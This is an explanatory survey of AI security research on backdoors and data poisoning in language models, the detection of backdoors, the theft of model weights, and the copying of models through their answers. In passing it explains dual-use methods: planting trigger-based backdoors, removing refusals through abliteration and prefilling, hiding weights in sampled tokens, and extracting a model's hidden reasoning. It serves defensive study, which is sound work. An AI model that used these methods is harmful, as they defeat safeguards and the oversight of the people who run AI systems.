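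Draganov and colleagues also found that the poison's effect depended on its percentage of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who increased the clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold with little effect. A plausible explanation is that clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger phrase, so they do little to weaken what the model has learned about it, whereas every clean example competes with a general liking for something. If so, the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant for backdoors but not for all poisoning.

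### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't see the training data, so it has to examine the weights. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. Teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) highlights two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but it works best when the models are small and the detector has similar models to learn from. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing power but held up better on larger models.

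TrojAI scored detectors by the probability that they rate a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. That round included only poisoned models that showed the target behaviour on more than 95% of triggered inputs. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly 0.5. A less reliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try many times. The problem is not universal, since weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question answering.

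Reconstructing a trigger for a language model is hard because the number of possible phrases is enormous. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by exploiting memorisation. The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
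2. It extracts strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from the usual answer, and the rest of the prompt has unusually little interaction with it.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that made a model write insecure code. An approximate trigger is often enough, because part of the original phrase can set off the behaviour. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be 20%. The rate matters a great deal to anyone scanning a public library of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 5%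 of clean ones, fewer than two in every 100 alarms would be real.

The method also depends on the model revealing its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

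Other detectors examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it processes a prompt. The simplest is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic reported probes that scored above 99% on the same kind of scale as TrojAI's, but for telling apart prompts rather than models. The probes needed no knowledge of the trigger, but Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself and left open whether the method would work on other backdoors. TrojAI trained its probes on prompts with known triggers. They averaged 0.998 when the target text in the poisoned examples came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later.

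A probe can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through most of the network, because the trigger's signal travelled separately from the model's ordinary representation of language. Finding that signal may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features identify a trigger almost perfectly but do not control the behaviour that follows.

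A company can also check each prompt while the model is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares the model with a smaller "draft" model that proposes its next tokens, and treats frequent disagreement as a sign of a backdoor. It missed at most 0.3% of triggered prompts in the main experiments, but it can fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, and it tends to raise false alarms on short answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, and reports false alarms on 5.2% to 7.6% of clean prompts. At that rate, a support desk with 1,000 messages a day would have to investigate 52 to 76 clean ones.

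Some false alarms from backdoor detectors point to real weaknesses that nobody planted. TrojAI found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like planted triggers and that an attacker can exploit in the same way. Code reviewers also struggle to tell a deliberate flaw from a mistake, but they can at least read the code and ask its author.

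### What cryptography rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Its first construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects software updates. Suppose a company hires an outsider to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The outsider trains an honest classifier, then adds a check that approves the loan if certain details of the application form a valid signature on the rest. The outsider holds the secret key, so they can adjust any application to pass the check. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find an application that the altered and honest classifiers treat differently.

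Someone who can read the model might notice the signature check, so the second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that draw random numbers and then learn how to combine features built from them. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret. For one such algorithm, telling the two sets of numbers apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The proofs depend on assumptions of this kind, so the guarantee would no longer hold if someone found a fast way to forge signatures or solve that problem.

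The theorem covers an attacker who controls the training process or its randomness, and its second construction does not apply to the way developers normally train large language models. It also has little bearing on an attacker who can only contribute data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that backdoors planted through contributed data cannot have the same protection, at least when the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training on labelled examples installs the rule in a model, then that training is a way to learn the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can use it to recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either.

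In this proof, the defender already has examples of the trigger, but a company that has not yet noticed an attack has none, so Kaneko's result helps most after an incident. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. The pessimistic theorem is more relevant to a downloaded model, because the model's maker controlled everything.

### The support assistant's old tickets

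The company with the support assistant faces both situations. Somebody else trained its base model, and strangers wrote half of every ticket it used for fine-tuning. The company can verify the model's signature and scan the weights, preferably both before and after fine-tuning. It can also hash and sign the ticket archive, but the checksum will still match if the tickets were poisoned before they were hashed.

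Suppose a fraudster wants the assistant to approve a refund whenever a message contains a certain phrase. He can put the phrase into as many messages as he likes, but the assistant learns to produce the replies, which employees wrote. To link the phrase to approval, he would have to get employees to approve refunds for messages containing it, for example by buying cheap goods and returning them with acceptable complaints. Even then, the complaint already explains the refund, so the model is less likely to learn anything from the phrase. Souly's and Bowers's attackers chose both the input and the desired output, so their figures of 250 and 32 do not show how many tickets the fraudster would need. A dishonest employee who can edit replies could carry out the attack much more easily, and Bowers's figure is a closer guide to that threat.

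The company can record who wrote each message and reply, limit how many tickets any one customer contributes, and have a second employee approve replies that granted money before it trains on them. It can also search for odd strings that appear in many successful refund requests. That search would miss a trigger made of ordinary words, and such triggers work. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of agents with backdoored tools, found that combinations of two or three words activated the backdoor more than 94% of the time and misfired on fewer than 0.3% of ordinary queries. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they happen, since no one can guarantee clean data.

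A convincing detector would have to work against attackers who know how it works, on weak backdoors as well as reliable ones, and on triggers that are topics or situations rather than fixed phrases. It would also need testing on hundreds of clean models, including some with accidental shortcuts, before anyone could trust its false-alarm rate. Where Goldwasser's constructions apply, no such detector can exist, and a buyer would need proof of how the maker trained the model, including where its random numbers came from. For data from strangers, the most useful result would be a training method that guarantees a limit on how much such data can change the model's behavior. The company could then sign a statement about its assistant such as "no 300 tickets written by customers can make this model approve a refund that it would otherwise refuse".

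## Protecting model weights from theft

The owner of stolen model weights can't disable them the way an administrator can disable a leaked password. The thief's copy runs on the thief's own computers without connecting to the owner's systems, and it works for as long as someone keeps the file, even if the owner trains a new model.

Conventional security also deals with secrets that can't be reissued once stolen. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, recalls that Chinese state hackers took 22 million US government personnel records and many fingerprints. China also stole much of the design of the F-35 fighter, but whoever steals an aircraft design still has to build the aircraft. According to RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture,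 which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Only five are specific to AI, and two of those copy a model through its answers instead of breaking in. A conventional security engineer would recognize the other 33, such as exploiting software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, stealing credentials, compromising suppliers, bribing employees and entering the building. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date.

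RAND sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level (SL) for each, meaning the protection a system needs to stop that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
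| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network |

The higher levels also require redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer failed one time in ten, two layers would fail together one time in 100, and four would fail together one time in 10,000. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent, and an administrator with broad access may be able to switch off several at once.

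The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions about the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement is hard to settle from past cases, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

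The company with the support assistant can ignore most of this debate, since SL2 covers the attackers it is likely to face. But it has an extra reason to protect the weights. Models can memorise training examples, so the weights may contain names and addresses from old tickets, which the company can't reissue either.

### Why weights are hard to lock away

A company can keep a cryptographic key inside a hardware security module, a device that signs messages on request without revealing the key. Nobody has built an equivalent for large models, though RAND recommends developing one. The weights must be unencrypted while the chips that run the model, called accelerators, use them to produce each token. A popular service keeps copies of the weights on many machines, and researchers need daily access to fine-tune the model and study its internals.

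*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats the volume of ordinary use as the thief's main advantage, because customers expect to query the model an enormous number of times a day. It also names two advantages for the defender: the weights are a very large file, and a model server does predictable work, multiplying matrices and sending out text. Research ideas offer the defender neither advantage. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not a trillion numbers, and RAND judges in a July 2026 report that ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation.

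### Fewer access paths

The most conventional measure is to limit the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

A narrower interface eases the conflict between research access and security by letting researchers submit jobs and receive results without handling the weights file. However, code that can read the weights can also hide pieces of them in its results. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows only tested and signed code to run near the weights. This slows research, which consists largely of trying new code, and it still depends on a reviewer noticing the leak.

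### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is using it. The hardware sets aside an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The owner's key server releases the key to the weights only if the chip sends a signed statement showing that the code running in that area is on an approved list. Even an administrator who controls the operating system can't copy the decrypted weights.

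RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so they cannot protect the weights alone. Commercial chipmakers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, which is a problem for anyone who rents machines in someone else's building.

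Attackers can also misuse approved code. If one approved routine copies a block of memory and another sends a block to the network, each is harmless in its normal place, but an attacker who can run them in sequence can send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that current products have no mechanism against such combinations. A research design called Ascend-CC checks the order of tasks as well as the code. The alternative is to run only larger routines that someone has verified as a whole, which is more work for the developer. New hardware features take years to develop, so a company that wants them by 2029 has to negotiate with chipmakers now.

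### Limits on outgoing data

A bandwidth limit exploits the size of the file. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. A service that emits a billion tokens a day, at four bytes each, sends out 4 gigabytes. If the hardware lets out no more than that, the file equals 250 days of the service's entire output. More generally, the theft takes

t = S / (k × f × B) days,

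where S is the size of the file, B is the amount of data that may leave each day, k is the factor by which the thief can compress the file, and f is the share of the output the thief can use without being noticed.

A change in any of these quantities can weaken the defence. A service a thousand times busier needs a limit a thousand times higher, which would let a thief copy the whole file in six hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) focuses on compression (k). A thief can compress a model further than a developer who needs it to run fast and well for customers, because the thief can accept slow decompression and some loss of quality. Tenfold compression would cut the 250 days in the first example to 25. Services that produce images or video also need more bandwidth than text-only services, so the paper suggests separating the servers that hold the weights from those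 that assemble the final output.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. They state their assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This isn't always true of small models. If the support company had stored its fine-tuning as a 50-megabyte add-on to a public model, 1,000 replies a day of 300 tokens each would add up to 50 megabytes in about six weeks.

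A patient thief who has hacked a server could also hide the weights in the model's ordinary replies. The choice of each token is partly random, so the server can pick plausible tokens that encode the weights. To catch this, the owner can record the seed that determined the random choices, rerun some of the replies on a trusted machine and look for tokens that don't match. Even uncompromised machines sometimes produce slightly different outputs from the same seed, so the owner needs a statistical test to decide when the mismatches are suspicious.

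*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) provides a test that a model's owner can check after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In experiments on four models, the test quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed, but some who accounted for it and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 replies.

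At 0.03 bits per token, the billion-token service would leak 3.75 megabytes a day, and leaking the terabyte would take about 730 years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens. If that key unlocks a backup of the weights stored elsewhere, the thief does not need to get the large file past the limit.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing network data. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to work with, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Both groups could be right, depending on how much data a company has to send out. These limits also don't prevent someone from physically carrying the weights out on a disk.

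### Where frontier companies stand

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. They include limits on outgoing bandwidth, a second employee's approval for access, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. The company aims to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. This goal excludes state hackers who can develop new attack chains. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which the report defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

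*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Ladish had guessed between SL2 and SL3 two years earlier. Neither describes an audit behind the estimate, and the level of protection varies a lot between individual measures. Anthropic's ban on unapproved software belongs to SL4, but its bandwidth limits fall short of SL4 because the network enforces them rather than dedicated hardware. Anthropic also excludes insiders with access to the weights from the threats it defends against, which falls short even of SL3, since that level is supposed to stop disgruntled employees. Less is public about OpenAI. Its policy promises extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, but the details are vague or missing, according to the assessment.

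A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet defend against sophisticated insiders and state attackers. Anthropic expects this to get harder because new data centres come from providers with uneven security, attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences, and each restriction on legitimate access makes theft more attractive. Its latest scaling policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

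Critics dispute whether Anthropic meets even its narrower promise. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a promise to stop corporate espionage must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Anthropic's models through their own clouds. A cloud provider controls the building and the machines, so the gaps in confidential computing matter in practice here.

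An incident in April 2026 shows how much easier it is to recover from stolen access than from stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had taken any weights, but if someone had, responding that quickly would not have undone the theft.

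### The attempt to reach SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible. In the talk *Security*, its co-leader Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people who wanted US companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The task force now has a technical group of 100 and wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Its first draft standard, published in March 2026, assumes an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

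Under the draft, the company does its AI work on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Anything too large for the bandwidth limit travels between enclaves on encrypted disks, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

A model on an isolated network can't serve customers over the internet, so a company that sells access to it has to keep other copies outside that network, and a thief would target those copies instead. The draft is mainly for companies that use AI to do their own research, and RAND says that protecting a public service at SL5 needs more research.

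Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the figure was not well calibrated. He also cited a RAND estimate of up to five years of research and development, which from early 2024 would end in early 2029, close to the task force's target. Anthropic is less optimistic and doubts in its safety roadmap that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years. It has postponed its more ambitious security research to work on a long list of smaller improvements due by July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the models most worth stealing could exist well before anyone can protect them at SL5.

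People also disagree about whether companies can protect model weights well enough without government help. RAND thinks they will probably need help from the national security community, partly because a company can interview an applicant's references but can't run a government clearance investigation. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting but leave open whether that is enough. Ladish argues that a company that spends a third of its budget on security falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

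Government help may not be enough to protect model weights. The US had a strong incentive to protect the F-35 program, but Chinese hackers got in through its less secure contractors. Government help could solve the problem of competition and supply skills that companies lack, but companies would still depend on suppliers with weak security.

### After theft or open release

Anyone who holds a model's weights, whether stolen or openly released, can train away its refusals, as Karnofsky warned. Ladish's research group did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

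Tamper-resistant training tries to build safeguards that survive this. The developer simulates the attacker during training and looks for weights θ that minimise

L_useful(θ) + λ · average over attacks A of L_harm(A(θ)).

The first term measures errors on ordinary tasks. In the second, A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L_harm is high when the altered model does harmful tasks well. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. A related approach produces "self-destructing" models, which lose their general abilities when someone fine-tunes them for harm.

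The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulates. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two that involve no fine-tuning. Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Prefilling writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Both worked against recent safeguards because the harmful knowledge from pre-training was still in the model. Earlier evaluations had concentrated on fine-tuning, although an attacker would probably try these simpler methods first. The paper proposes adding abliteration to the simulated attacks, which made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful. This still prepares the model only for attacks that someone has thought of.

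Published results are also hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks, threat model and measure of success, which *TamperBench* (2026) describes as a crisis in the field's evaluations. A defence that survives 1,000 steps of fine-tuning in one paper may fail after 2,000, or after the attacker changes the learning rate. TamperBench tests 21 models against the same nine attacks, including fine-tuning in other languages and fine-tuning that teaches a model to accept jailbreaks.

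A shared test can show which defence is stronger, but it can't show that any defence is permanent. Even a model that never saw dangerous material can learn it if a thief trains the model on it. Tamper resistance can therefore only make misuse more expensive, and a developer deciding whether to publish weights would want to know how much the cheapest successful attack costs compared with training a similar model from scratch.

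## Limiting what can be copied by querying a model

An attacker can copy much of what makes a model valuable without breaking into the server that holds its weights, by opening an account, asking questions and keeping the answers. In conventional security, an engineer would look for this kind of theft in the access log, where a clerk who copies a whole customer table stands out against normal use. A model's owner has no such baseline, because an honest customer may also want a million answers, and the owner can't tell from a single question what the customer will do with the reply.

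### Recovering exact weights

Just before a language model picks its next token, it calculates a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector g, and multiplies it by a matrix W. This matrix has h columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary. The result, z = Wg, gives every token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. V is much larger than h. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, V is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

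Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this difference in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. To illustrate their method, suppose a toy model with V = 5 and h = 2 produces the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1) for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
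| refund | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| order | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| sorry | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the scores. In every row, C equals B minus A, and the scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of A and B, because W has only two columns. The table of scores therefore has rank 2. In a real model, rounding errors make such relations inexact, so the attacker calculates the table's singular values, which measure how far its columns spread in each independent direction. Here they are 9.49, 4.47 and 0. Two are not zero, so the model's width is 2. Against a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than h columns and looks for the point where the singular values drop sharply.

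Columns A and B also reveal the final layer, W, but only up to a linear transformation. Side by side, they form the matrix WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker can't determine G from the scores, because a model with final layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹g would produce the same scores: (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg.

No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The attackers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual favourite, R. If y is the reported log probability, the score of token i relative to R is

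z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Repeating this for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries and gives one column of the table.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of OpenAI's ada model (1,024) for $1 and its whole final layer for $4, with the company's permission. For babbage, which is twice as wide, the costs were $2 and $12. They found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the final layers would cost ten times as much. The final layer holds about 2% of the parameters in the smallest LLaMA, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it.

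OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding customers from combining a bias with log probabilities in the same query would make the attack about ten times more expensive but wouldn't stop it. An attacker could still raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then infer the token's score from the bias required. Removing the bias setting would block this workaround too, but some customers use the setting to control the model's output.

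Khilar (2026) reports in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that nobody has extended the attack beyond the last layer, and argues that a cleverer method would not solve the problem, because many different versions of an earlier layer produce identical outputs. In one of Khilar's toy models, an attacker could not determine 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix below the last layer, because changing them had no effect on any output. Khilar leaves open whether this can be proved for realistic models. It also gives a model's owner limited reassurance, since a thief who wants a working copy can use any weights that produce the same outputs.

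### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student's weights are adjusted to reduce

L = − Σ log q(y | x),

where y is the teacher's answer to prompt x and q is the probability that the student gives it. Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. A student learns faster from full scores, which show how likely the teacher considered every token, but it can also learn from the text alone. A provider can hide the scores and still have a useful product, but it can't hide the text.

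According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

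A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. This looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports the figures as 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts:

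| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

Some of this traffic consisted of genuine questions from users. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had logged their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic can't stop a company from buying transcripts by banning its account, because the company doesn't need one.

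The labs particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, because it shows a student model the intermediate steps. Anthropic returns a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning, so that later requests can build on that reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into text. Another lab tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few techniques that worked in a larger attack. Editing the part of a conversation that precedes the reasoning is a common way to get Claude to reveal it, and Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from doing this.

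### What account patterns can show

Account patterns can show that many accounts belong to one operation, but they are less useful for telling a copier from a busy customer. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. An honest customer could match that rate, about one exchange every 100 seconds, by running a coding agent all day. A limit of 100 exchanges a day per account would inconvenience that customer, while the copier would need about 30,000 accounts to keep up the same volume, not many more than Anthropic had already counted in the spring.

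Identity checks make each account more expensive, but Uren describes a grey market that gets around them by using forged documents or recruiting people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China also buy access through this market, sometimes for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they sell the logs to model makers. Uren therefore expects American attempts to disrupt the market to have little effect.

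In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the copiers already check answers for signs of such countermeasures.

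Query traffic can't show how much of a student model's capability came from its teacher. Measuring that would require retraining the student without the copied answers. The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the difficulty. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

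The agencies repeated the accusation in September, and OpenAI made its own against Moonshot, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1, which can't be right because R1 came out in January 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. Anthropic names only its Opus models in its account of Moonshot's campaign. The evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that K3 depends on Fable.

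### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Lichtenberg (2026) says the broader debate is over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral and common technique and notes that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment.

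Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the purpose. Training a rival model on the answers is a breach of contract if the provider's terms forbid it. The ministry's comparison doesn't excuse either act, because the Chinese models it mentions are openly available and nobody needs a false identity to use them. "Theft" is a poor description of copying answers that the provider sells to everyone, but a better one of extracting hidden reasoning, which Anthropic had withheld.

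### Training data in the answers

Queries can also reveal text from the training data. As a model learns to predict its training examples, it memorises some passages nearly word for word, especially those that occur many times. An attacker can extract such a passage by typing its beginning and letting the model continue. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found another way, asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model eventually began producing other text, and the researchers collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

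Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular text x was in the training set. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the text. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain illness, knowing that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the illness. The simplest test is to calculate the model's loss on x, −log p(x), and infer that x was in the training set if the loss is unusually low. But a common phrase has a low loss even if it wasn't in the training set, so a better test compares the model's loss on x with that of other models trained without x.

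For large language models, it is unclear what it means for a text to have been in the training set. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can know much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and Wikipedia without having seen the book. Similarly, if the training set contains a paragraph, a copy with one comma changed was not in the training set, yet the model has learned almost everything in it. Counting near-copies as members would require a similarity threshold, and there is no obvious one to choose.

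Researchers also struggle to check whether their membership tests work. Retraining a large model without one text is too expensive, and developers seldom publish their training sets. After a model has been trained, some researchers therefore collect texts they believe it hasn't seen. If these are newer than the training data, a test can appear to detect membership when it only detects recent topics.

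### Differential privacy

A person whose address is in the data has a more practical question, which is how much more an attacker can learn from this model than from one trained without her record. Differential privacy limits that difference. Let M be a training algorithm that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

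P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain ticket was in the training set. If δ is small enough to ignore, studying the model can't raise his estimate above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52% for ε = 0.1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8. This limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, and few other defences in AI security offer such a guarantee.

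At each training step, the usual method calculates a gradient for each example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. Shrinking the gradients limits the influence of each example, and the noise hides what remains of it, but the noise also hides some of what the model should learn. Larger batches reduce this problem but require more computing power.

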